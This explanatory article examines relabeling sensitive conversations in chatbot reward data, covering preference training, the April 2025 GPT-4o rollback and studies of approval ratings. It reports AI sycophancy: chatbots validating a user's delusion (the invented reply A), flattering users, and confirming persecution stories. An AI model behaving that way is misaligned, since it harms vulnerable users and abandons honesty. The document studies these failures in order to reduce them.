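# Relabeling sensitive conversations instead of removing them from reward data

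## What does it mean to relabel a conversation?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT is trained partly on what users liked. Users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply, or choose between two replies, and the company that runs the chatbot can use those clicks, called user approval labels, in training. The clicks are a fair guide to quality when the reply is a recipe or a spreadsheet formula. They are a worse guide in sensitive conversations, in which the user shows distress or signs of mental illness, relies heavily on the chatbot, or strongly holds the belief under discussion. In those conversations, the user may approve of a reply because it agrees with them, and the agreement may harm them.

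A developer who worries about this can discard such conversations from the training material or relabel them. Relabeling keeps the conversation but replaces the user's verdict with a judgment from another source, such as a set of written rules, a clinician or a second language model.

### How a click becomes a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines how the company behind ChatGPT trains its models. Engineers take a model that has already learned to predict text and fine-tune it on ideal replies written by people or by existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The signals together cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply, and their relative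 weights shape the model's final behavior.

People cannot rate replies as fast as training produces them, so developers train another model, called a reward model, to do it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard method, which is to collect human preferences, fit a reward model to them, and then optimize the chatbot against the reward model's scores. The reward data are the conversations, replies and labels used to fit the reward model.

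Reward data usually consists of preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt, two replies, and a record of which reply somebody chose. Pairs are popular because people find it easier to compare two replies than to score one out of ten. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a rater may not know whether a reply deserves 7.3 or 8.1, yet may confidently pick the better of two.

This section and later ones use an invented example. After an hour of writing to a chatbot, a user says that the aircraft passing over their house are inserting thoughts into their head, and asks whether the chatbot believes them. Reply A agrees, saying that the flights are too regular to be chance and that the user is right to trust what they notice. The user gives it a thumbs-up. Reply B, which the same model drafted for the same message, acknowledges how frightened the user is, states plainly that aircraft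 cannot put thoughts into anyone's mind, and suggests calling a doctor or a trusted friend. The example closely follows an exchange in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), where the reply OpenAI presents as desirable resembles B but adds some breathing and grounding exercises.

Suppose the developer stores this as a pair, with A as the chosen reply and B as the rejected one. The reward model gives each reply a single number, its score, and a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model turns the two scores into a predicted choice:

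P(A chosen over B) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that a rater picks A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5. Lambert notes that the probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices more probable. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. With A recorded as chosen, the penalty is 0.31, and training widens A's lead a little. Swapping the label makes B the recorded choice. The replies and scores stay the same, but the penalty rises to 1.31 and training pushes the two scores in the opposite direction. The size of the push grows with how wrong the prediction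 was (0.73 for the swapped label against 0.27 for the original), so changing one label can more than cancel the original label's effect.

A reply with only a thumbs-up has no rejected reply to pair it with, so it needs slightly different treatment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model at Meta from heart-shaped "Love" reactions. Each training example held up to ten turns of history, the user's latest message, the reply, and a yes-or-no label for whether the reply received a Love reaction. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages did, so the researchers raised the share of positive examples to 10% in a dataset of one million. The model's score estimates the probability that a reply will receive a Love reaction. If the aircraft conversation were used to train a model of this type, the data would include reply A as a positive example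 and leave out reply B.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of user approval going wrong as a reward began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started a two-day rollout of an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Such behavior is called sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user where correction or caution is called for. OpenAI said the model had also been validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

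The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company added that user feedback can favor more agreeable replies and had likely amplified the shift. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, which had produced replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous."

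The checks before launch did not stop it. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of those that governed deployment measured sycophancy. The results were also favorable in A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new version and compare their behavior with everyone else's. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. According to the Times, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user, and employees opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI launched anyway because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision.

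By Sunday the company had concluded that the behavior was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions that precede every conversation), and on Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback that took about a day.

OpenAI's published account tentatively attributes the problem to a combination of changes. The Times reports more directly that the teams that investigated HH found that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. Neither account compares the same update trained with and without the new reward from thumbs ratings, which would show how much that reward contributed. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too, but OpenAI kept it to avoid losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. If GG already flattered users, the reward added in April cannot be the whole explanation.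 The episode is good evidence that training on approval clicks can make a model worse while every aggregate measure of user satisfaction improves. It is weaker evidence about how large that effect was, and other studies address whether users in general prefer harmful agreement.

The A/B test and the thumbs reward both measured what users liked, so the test was poorly suited to catching an error that came from giving users what they liked.

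### Four choices for one record

In the stored aircraft conversation, reply A has a thumbs-up. The developer can keep that label, reduce its weight, discard the conversation, or relabel it.

Keeping the original label is less risky if another reward counteracts it. Han and colleagues noticed that their Love model penalized proper refusals, since people seldom send a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request. They tried filtering out such examples with a lightweight safety classifier, but this helped only marginally, and they left the data largely unchanged. They relied on a separate safety reward, trained on expert annotations, to correct the bias. For the aircraft user, this works only if the safety reward recognizes agreement with a delusion as unsafe. A reward model trained like Meta's, on adversarial prompts and replies with harmful intent, may well miss this agreement because the aircraft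 user has no harmful intent and reply A is friendly.

Down-weighting can apply to a whole signal or to a single record. Han and colleagues applied it to a whole signal, the Love reward, giving it a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 while holding the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. At 0.3, hearts rose by 28% in live tests, but scores for helpfulness and safety fell. At 0.1, hearts rose by 9.7% and helpfulness fell less. Such a weight applies equally to all conversations, so lowering it enough to protect the aircraft user also discards useful information about recipes.

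The finer-grained version estimates how trustworthy each label is. *RE-PO* (2025) gives an example in which the prompt asked for only a category number. The chosen reply gave the right number and then rambled through unrelated problems, while the rejected one gave the right number and a short explanation. The method assigned that label a confidence of about 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the label counted for very little. This suits labels that look like accidental errors. But a thumbs-up from someone experiencing a delusion is deliberate, and if many such users approve of agreement, their labels will look consistent with one another and may pass as reliable.

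Discarding a conversation removes the user's message along with the bad label. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline for Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger that applies strict privacy and safety filters first, so the conversations they catch never reach an annotator or a reward model. A discarded message may have been a rare example of how people in that state write. A reward model with few or no examples of a kind of conversation may score it unreliably, a gap known as a blind spot.

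Relabeling is the attempt to get rid of the thumbs-up without losing the message.

### Three procedures under one name

People use the word for at least three different operations, and they preserve different amounts of the original record.

The most literal way to relabel a conversation is to keep the message, the history and both replies, and change only which reply is marked as better. In the aircraft case, the developer marks B as chosen and A as rejected. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) does this at scale with public comparisons from Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots' replies. It reports that an AI judge, given the same prompts and pairs of replies, matched the original human label about 68% of the time. For everyday questions, it is reasonable to treat the other 32% as the judge's errors, as the researchers did. In a sensitive conversation,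 the disagreement may be exactly what the developer wants, so the rate of agreement with users is little evidence of whether the new labels are better.

A more basic limit of changing stored labels is that the right reply may not be in the file. Suppose both drafts had agreed with the aircraft user, one blaming the government and the other a neighbor. Swapping the label would then teach the reward model to prefer one delusion over another. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, give this kind of case as a reason why flipping suspect labels generally did worse than removing the pairs. They compared 13 methods of cleaning preference data. In one, six reward models voted on which labels were wrong, and a separate reward model then scored the trained chatbot. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety, the chatbot scored 6.32 with no cleaning, 8.48 after removing the suspect pairs and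 3.18 after flipping them. On Anthropic-HH, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, flipping was nearly as good as removal (7.01 against 7.29, compared with 6.00 with no cleaning).

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese company Skywork AI, got the opposite result in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They flipped pairs that their checks had rejected and found consistent gains. Adding the flipped pairs to the training data of their best 8-billion-parameter reward model raised its average over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. The most likely reason the two studies differ is who decided that a label was wrong. Liu and colleagues had people verify a core set of labels under a detailed protocol, and they showed similar verified examples to the AI judges. When the AI judges filtered the data without that help, the gain was only 0.1 points. Flipping helps when the judge is right and one of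 the replies is good. Neither study isolated conversations about delusion or distress, where both conditions are harder to meet.

A developer can avoid the limits of the stored replies by keeping only the user's latest message and the conversation that led up to it. The chatbot writes new replies, and a rule, a rubric (a list of weighted criteria) or an AI judge scores them. The developer discards the old replies along with any thumbs-up they received, since the user never saw the new ones. Nie and colleagues used stored messages this way, though their reward models aimed mainly at engaging conversation. For each message, a chatbot generated several candidate replies, a reward model scored them, and the best one entered the training set only if it cleared a threshold. They also used models of users' thumbs-up clicks as a supplementary score, but judged them unsuitable as a direct reward in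 reinforcement learning.

Earlier turns can still influence fresh replies because they remain in the conversation history. When Nie and colleagues tried to reduce emoji use, they stripped every emoji from the text that the reward model saw. The chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps, because the model was imitating its own earlier turns. An hour of agreement about aircraft could plausibly have a similar effect. A developer who scores only the last reply may also need to edit the history or include conversations cut off at an earlier point.

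In the remaining procedure, an expert writes the ideal reply. This also keeps the user's message, but the expert adds text instead of a score. The developer can train the chatbot to imitate the expert's reply directly, in the fine-tuning stage that comes before any rewards. The developer can also pair it with the stored reply, marking the expert's version as chosen and reply A as rejected, which keeps A as an example of what to avoid. Nie and colleagues had annotators rewrite poor replies according to set guidelines as well as rank them. In its later mental-health work, OpenAI likewise had some clinicians write ideal replies and some rate the replies of different models.

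A clinician's reply to the aircraft user is one good answer to one message, and a chatbot that imitates it may not respond well when the next user blames the radio. If someone can turn the clinician's criteria into a score, they can use it to grade any number of replies to any number of messages, including replies that no clinician would have thought to write.

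## Do users' approval labels reward the wrong replies?

Relabeling takes work, and developers would have little reason to do it if users' approval labels were mostly sound. The case for relabeling assumes that people reward agreement even when it is mistaken. Researchers have tested this assumption by analyzing existing preference labels and by having people use or rate chatbots that differ in how agreeable they are. They found that people favor agreeable replies only slightly in ordinary conversations, where the agreement is often deserved. The preference is stronger in some conversations that resemble sensitive ones, but there is less evidence about those.

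### What early preference data rewarded

In an early test, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 15,000 pairs of replies, labeled by crowdworkers, from the helpfulness part of Anthropic-HH (also called HH-RLHF). GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's own views. A statistical model then predicted the crowdworker's choice from a weighted sum of these features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

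Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the features that best predicted whether crowdworkers would choose a reply. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and the crowdworkers also favored truthful replies.

The researchers also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers usually preferred a correction with an explanation to a reply that agreed persuasively, but they did so less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. The reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, scored persuasive agreement above a bare correction 95% of the time. This was partly because the bare correction lacked an explanation, since the reward model usually scored a correction with an explanation above agreement. On the hardest misconceptions, though,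 it still scored agreement higher 45% of the time.

The crowdworkers in that experiment did not hold the misconceptions, and Sharma and colleagues expected this to make their labels more reliable than a believer's. The aircraft user is a believer, so the same reasoning suggests that a thumbs-up from them is less reliable.

### Agreement with valid and invalid claims

The 2023 analysis treated a match with the user's views as one feature, whether those views were right or wrong. But agreeing with a user who is right is good service. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) separates the two cases, counting agreement as sycophancy only where it is inappropriate.

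To measure it, they had a language model grade each conversation. The grader first gave each of the user's claims one of seven validity labels:

- **Valid:** accurate and well supported.
- **Partially valid:** true in part, but missing an important qualification.
- **Invalid:** factually wrong.
- **Unsupported:** open to testing, but without solid evidence behind it.
- **Contested:** a matter on which experts or reasonable people disagree.
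- **Religious or value-based:** rooted in faith or moral commitments that evidence cannot settle.
- **Unverifiable:** about the user's own experience, such as a boss shouting at them.

The grader then rated the reply's agreeableness on a seven-step scale, from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). On a test set of 299 replies, its judgment of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human labelers 92% of the time.

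The researchers applied the grader to three datasets of human choices and kept the conversations that contained at least one claim, which left 41,783 graded instances. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers judged replies as if the requests were their own. On the voting site Chatbot Arena, users compared replies to their own prompts. Community Alignment, built to study differences in values, drew annotators from five countries.

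The main measure, the gap, is the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was the more agreeable one minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one. In HH-RLHF those shares were 35.5% and 24.9%, and the rest were ties, so the gap is +10.6 points.

| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
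| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable, from a user closed to disagreement | +5.6 | +17.2 | −1.4 |

In HH-RLHF, the gap is far larger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. In Community Alignment, it is small throughout and turns slightly negative on invalid moral claims, where annotators leaned towards the reply that agreed less. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. If people simply liked flattery, the gap should be large everywhere, including when the user is wrong.

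A stricter count gives a similar result. Preferred replies were only 2.3 points more likely than rejected ones to contain inappropriate agreement in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. They were also less likely to challenge a user who was right, by 2.5, 4.1 and 0.7 points respectively. In Chatbot Arena, preferred replies differed from rejected ones more in avoiding unwarranted criticism than in agreeing inappropriately. A developer who treated every preference for agreement as sycophancy would discard sound judgments.

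The findings are less reassuring about sensitive conversations. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three datasets to thumbs ratings, because its voters judge replies to their own messages. It also has the +23.4 gap on invalid moral and interpersonal claims, such as a one-sided account of a quarrel. Its overall gap grew from 7.8 points when little was at stake to 16.3 when a mistake could do serious harm. In HH-RLHF, the gap shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 as the stakes rose.

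Users' openness to disagreement also matters. The grader rated users as low in openness if they were defensive, emotionally charged or treated the matter as settled. In Chatbot Arena, voters who made invalid claims but invited criticism slightly preferred the less agreeable reply, with a gap of −3.5. The aircraft user, who asks to be believed after an hour of conversation, would probably be rated low in openness.

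None of these categories isolates delusions. The grading scheme divides unverifiable claims into grounded and distorted, and the distorted group includes beliefs about being harmed in implausible ways, which fits the aircraft user. But the reported preference gaps combine the two groups, so claims about being shouted at by a boss and claims about receiving thoughts from aircraft are counted together. Unsupported claims about oneself were too rare in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena for a gap to be reported. In Community Alignment, annotators leaned against replies that agreed with such claims, by 7.7 points.

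The choice of grader adds further uncertainty. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had three language models grade the same replies, any two gave the same verdict on inappropriate agreement 71% to 78% of the time. The overall gap was positive in every dataset with all three graders, so its direction is fairly certain, but the size of a gap in one narrow category is less certain.

The contrast between +23.4 and −2.3 shows that preference for agreement depends heavily on how a developer collects the labels. It does not prove that judging their own conversations makes people favor sycophantic replies, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, raters and rating instructions.

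### From a gap in the labels to a change in behavior

The Meta study of preference data audits labels but doesn't train a model on them. A separate experiment in the same paper trained a small model, but on scores from an AI judge. A gap in the labels changes a chatbot only if the reward model learns it and training then shifts the chatbot's replies in response.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarizes a theoretical analysis of that second step. To a first approximation, training pushes a chatbot towards endorsing users' beliefs if, among the replies it already writes, those that endorse the beliefs have a higher average reward than the others.

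Leaving ties aside, HH-RLHF's crowdworkers chose the more agreeable reply in about 59% of comparisons, which corresponds to a score advantage of roughly 0.35 under the Bradley-Terry formula. The figure for Community Alignment is 52.5%, an advantage of roughly 0.10.

Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In the idealized solution, training multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(score / β) and rescales the results to add up to one. A smaller β means a weaker penalty, so the model can move further. Suppose β is 0.2 and the starting model agrees with a certain kind of mistaken message 10% of the time. The trained model would agree 39% of the time if agreeing always added 0.35 to the score, and about 15% of the time if it added 0.10.

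This illustrative calculation assumes that the reward model gives the same bonus for agreement whether the user is right or wrong, and that the replies do not differ in other ways that affect the score. A reward model that could detect mistaken claims would do less damage. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model a general link between agreement and reward. Rewarding agreement with correct claims about recipes and spreadsheet formulas could therefore affect how the chatbot answers the aircraft user.

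The 2023 study offers some evidence from actual training. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, its feedback became more biased towards what users said they liked, and it repeated their mistakes more often. But another model repeated mistakes less often when the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 of its replies. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. Preference labels are thus one of several causes of sycophancy, and their effect depends on how a developer uses them.

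### Ratings from people with a stake in the answer

Most of those labels came from people with little at stake. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied personal advice, where users often want to hear that they did nothing wrong.

The researchers first measured how often 11 leading models affirmed a user's actions. On general requests for advice, the models did so about 48% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of these cases on average.

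Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants then tested the effects. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either affirmed their actions or disapproved of them.

After that live conversation, people who had talked to the affirming chatbot rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, or 25%. Their willingness to apologize or make amends was about half a point lower, or 10%. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where people's sense of being right rose by 43% to 62% and their willingness to make amends fell by 21% to 28%.

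Participants nevertheless rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality across the experiments, and in the live conversation they were 13% more likely to want to return for similar questions. A company that trained on such ratings would reward the replies that made people less willing to apologize.

The experiments compared affirmation with disapproval and had no neutral condition, partly because the researchers found that people often read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore do not show how users would rate a reply like B, which comforts the aircraft user and gently disagrees. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) is better suited to that question because it compares a sycophantic chatbot with an impartial one that presents several perspectives and, in two of its studies, with one that challenges the user.

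Another experiment suggests that users penalize a model for challenging them more than they reward it for extra flattery. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same model. They instructed one version to put accuracy before agreement, one to be more sycophantic and one to be less sycophantic, and gave the fourth no special instructions. In separate tests with a user who kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the version with no special instructions 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%.

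Participants rated their satisfaction with the accuracy-first version 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version. They also found the accuracy-first version less respectful than any of the others. But they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one. The ordinary model already agreed with users a great deal, so there may have been little room for higher ratings. If thumbs ratings follow the same pattern, approval labels would do little to encourage extreme flattery but would still penalize a model for becoming more candid.

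Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or how the model expressed it. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied warmth and agreement separately. A warmer, more human style did not significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so a friendly tone does not explain the effect of the affirming replies.

The evidence closest to the aircraft case comes from real thumbs ratings. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some of these, Claude emphatically confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. Users typically sought validation and built on it, and seldom tested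 the belief against reality.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received thumbs-up at rates above the baseline. This supports the worry that approval labels reward the wrong replies, but it is only a correlation. Users choose whether to rate a conversation, and people absorbed in a long personal exchange may be more likely to give a thumbs-up whatever the chatbot replies. Comparing users' ratings of an agreeing and a disagreeing reply to the same message would show whether agreement itself raises ratings.

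### Endorsement that raters overlook

An approval label can also fail because the rater does not notice what the reply endorsed. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) divides emotional support into three kinds of behavior. **Soothe** covers comfort, such as describing a feeling as understandable. **Reframe** covers offering another interpretation or gently questioning the user's moral judgment. **Endorse** covers agreeing with the user's account of why something happened or who is to blame, or intensifying the emotion. Endorse was almost statistically independent of the other two, so a very comforting reply may or may not take the user's side.

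The researchers collected 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. A version of GPT-5.6 answered each post three times, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other language models scored the replies.

Both roles made the replies more soothing. The friend replies contained more endorsement and less reframing than the ordinary ones, and the therapist replies did the opposite. The differences were modest, with endorsement 0.21 standard deviations higher in the friend replies and 0.10 lower in the therapist replies. The friend replies mostly agreed with the user's interpretation and moral verdict in a measured tone, without heightening the emotion, which makes the agreement easy to miss.

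Ninety-four adults without clinical training then rated 90 of the replies, and two clinically trained experts independently coded 60 of those. In the 30 cases where both experts found a particular form of endorsement, a majority of the lay raters noticed it in 18, or 60%. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be between 42% and 75%. Lay raters correctly recognized the absence of endorsement 86% of the time. The experts agreed only moderately with each other about endorsement, so their codes are an imperfect standard for judging the lay raters.

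The lay raters found all three kinds of reply about equally helpful, rating the ordinary replies 2.73, the friend's 2.87 and the therapist's 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. They correctly guessed which role had produced a reply more often than chance, so they were not blind to the roles.

Participants in the *Science* experiments clearly preferred affirmation, so their ratings would train a model towards it. Chi and colleagues found almost no preference either way. A reward model fitted to such ratings would do little to encourage or discourage endorsement, so a chatbot that already endorsed users' interpretations could continue to do so.

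The therapist replies challenged users' interpretations more often without losing much approval, so a candid reply need not be unpopular if it also offers comfort. This conclusion is provisional because the raters were reading about other people's troubles. Someone who had just written the post might care much more about whether the reply took their side.

Paying members of the public to rate replies in users' place would therefore not be enough. They lack the user's stake in the belief, but they can still fail to notice when a reply endorses it.

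### Do users know what they need?

One objection to overruling users is that they know more about their lives than any outside judge. A woman who writes that her manager undermines her has seen years of behavior that the chatbot has not. If she is right, asking her to consider the manager's perspective may be both wrong and hurtful. Chi and colleagues accept that endorsement can be appropriate when someone has suffered unfair treatment. A strong challenge to a valid claim is also an error under the Meta grading scheme.

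Some users also report that validation helped them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collected users' comments about ChatGPT. Some valued it as an accessible source of support and described benefits to their mental health, while others felt that its feedback was meaningless because it would validate any position. In a letter to *Science* about the experiments on personal advice, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University warned that reducing sycophancy might also reduce the empathy users perceive. The researchers replied that users expect a chatbot to be adviser, editor and neutral party at once, so no single human standard fits perfectly, according to Simanaitis Says' *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), a blog post that quotes the exchange.

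These are good reasons to keep users' labels in most conversations, but they are weaker when the user cannot see what is wrong with a reply. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers. Those who worked with an ordinary chatbot found the rule 5.9% of the time, compared with 29.5% for those who received random examples that fitted the rule. The chatbot tended to supply examples that matched the user's guess. Each example could be accurate and seem helpful, so the user would have no obvious reason to give a thumbs-down.

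Waiting for users to change their minds does not solve this either. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of Claude users, some people who sent messages the chatbot had drafted soon regretted it. But most of those who adopted a false belief and acted on it, sometimes losing money or relationships, still held the belief when the conversation ended. A developer who asked for a second rating a week later might therefore learn that a user regretted sending a message, but might not detect a false belief that the user still held.

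The same researchers also caution against overcorrecting, arguing that a chatbot that substitutes its own values for the user's can disempower that person, even when this is well intended. The user's values should count for a great deal in deciding whether to leave a marriage, but whether aircraft can insert thoughts is a question of fact, and the user's confidence is no evidence about the answer.

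The aircraft user may have given reply A a thumbs-up because it was kind, because being taken seriously was a relief, or because the user now feels more certain about the flights. The user is the best judge of the first two. A thumbs-up doesn't distinguish between these reasons, so a developer who wants to reward the kindness but not the agreement needs a label that scores them separately.

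## What does a reward model lose when these conversations are removed, and can written rules restore it?

Scoring kindness and agreement separately takes work, which a developer can avoid by discarding sensitive conversations. Removing them can affect training even though they are a tiny share of what people write to a chatbot. If the chatbot drafts a reply to a sensitive message during training, the reward model will still score it, based on what it learned from other kinds of conversation.

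### How a gap goes unnoticed

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.05% contained signs of suicidal thinking, and 0.03% suggested heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. The categories overlap, and the company warned that the estimates could change significantly. The shares of weekly users were larger, with about 0.07% showing possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% having conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

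If a developer's reward data mirrored this traffic, a million messages would include about 100 with signs of psychosis or mania, 500 with signs of suicidal thinking and 300 with signs of heavy attachment, or at most 900 in all. Suppose the reward model picks the better reply 75% of the time on every kind of message, and that discarding these 900 reduces it to guessing on messages like them. Its accuracy on those messages would fall from 75% to 50%, but its overall accuracy would fall only to about 74.98%. A general test of the reward model would not reveal so small a loss.

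Many reward datasets contain far fewer than a million messages. A random sample of 10,000 would contain, on average, one message with signs of psychosis or mania, and 37% of such samples would contain none. A reward model can therefore lack examples of these conversations even if nobody removes any. Relabeling the few that turn up may not be enough, so a developer may have to look for more.

### What a filter removes

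A developer has to find sensitive conversations before discarding them. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

A detector might recognize 99% of true cases (its sensitivity) and correctly pass 99.9% of ordinary messages (its specificity). In a million messages with 100 true cases, it would flag 99 of those cases and about 1,000 ordinary messages, so only about 9% of the flagged messages would be true cases. With 500 true cases, as for suicidal thinking, it would flag about 1,500 messages, and a third would be true cases.

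The ordinary messages a filter removes by mistake may be only a thousand in a million, but they are unlikely to be a random sample. They probably include a novelist drafting a paranoid character, a nurse asking about antipsychotic drugs, and someone worried about a brother's strange beliefs. These people should get a full answer, and their conversations would help a reward model learn when ordinary helpfulness is no longer appropriate. If the filter removes them, the reward data will lack these harmless cases as well as the ones the developer was worried about.

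The detector also misses some true cases, so discarding the conversations it flags removes only some of the bad labels and adds no good ones. At 99% sensitivity it misses one true case in 100, but at 80% it would miss 20, and each would stay in the data with its original thumbs-up.

Relabeling depends on the same detector. If a rule written for delusions is applied to the novelist's conversation, it may reward a reply that urges the novelist to see a doctor. The rules therefore also need to cover messages that look sensitive but call for a plain answer.

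### How reward models score unfamiliar conversations

A reward model trained without examples of a certain kind of message can do worse than guess when judging replies to such messages. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the paper behind the Anthropic-HH dataset, describes reward models trained on 42,000 comparisons each. The share of harmlessness comparisons, drawn from attempts to provoke harmful replies, ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The reward models trained with none did significantly worse than chance on harmlessness tests, probably because they had learned to favor the more helpful reply, which in many of these tests was the harmful one.

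Larger reward models were less sensitive to the mixture of comparisons and improved more steeply once it included some of the missing kind. But the smallest nonzero share tested was 10%, or about 4,200 comparisons, so the experiment does not show whether a few hundred would be enough.

In a separate test in the same paper, the researchers built a detector that measured how far a request lay from ordinary helpfulness data. Given one harmful and one ordinary request at random, it rated the harmful one as farther from that data about 85% of the time. Showing it ten harmful examples raised this to 94%. The test only covered recognizing requests, which is easier than judging replies to them, but it suggests that even ten retained conversations can be useful.

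Messages from people seeking counseling are closer to the sensitive conversations at issue. Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) collected 26,483 such messages for *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* and had language models reply to them. GPT-4o then scored the replies on seven principles that the researchers wrote with experts in social work and psychiatry. When two replies had clearly different scores, three leading reward models picked the higher-scoring one 57.9%, 69.2% and 87.3% of the time.

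Those reward models differ in many ways, so a controlled comparison is more informative. Zhang and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on a general preference dataset, with and without their counseling pairs. Including the pairs raised its accuracy on counseling tests from 81.7% to 97.5%, while its score on RewardBench, a widely used general test of reward models, rose only from 86.6% to 87.2%. A developer who checked only RewardBench would have missed the difference of nearly 16 points in counseling accuracy.

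The 97.5% probably overstates the gain in clinical judgment. GPT-4o supplied the labels for both training and testing, and two psychotherapists who checked 200 pairs agreed with those labels 92% and 85% of the time. A reward model that matches GPT-4o more closely than therapists do has probably learned some of GPT-4o's preferences. The 81.7% is far above chance, so much of what the model had learned from general conversations carried over to counseling.

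*PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test based on 118 cases of cognitive behavioral therapy, each with six sessions. It compares the counselor's original reply with replies that language models deliberately wrote with subtle flaws. The best of 16 reward models and AI judges preferred the counselor's reply to a single flawed one 86.5% of the time, but ranked it above four flawed ones only 67.0% of the time.

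Much of that drop is simple arithmetic, since four independent comparisons that are each 86.5% accurate would all be correct only 56% of the time. The drop still matters for training methods that generate several drafts and keep the highest-scoring one, because a single overrated draft can be selected over better ones.

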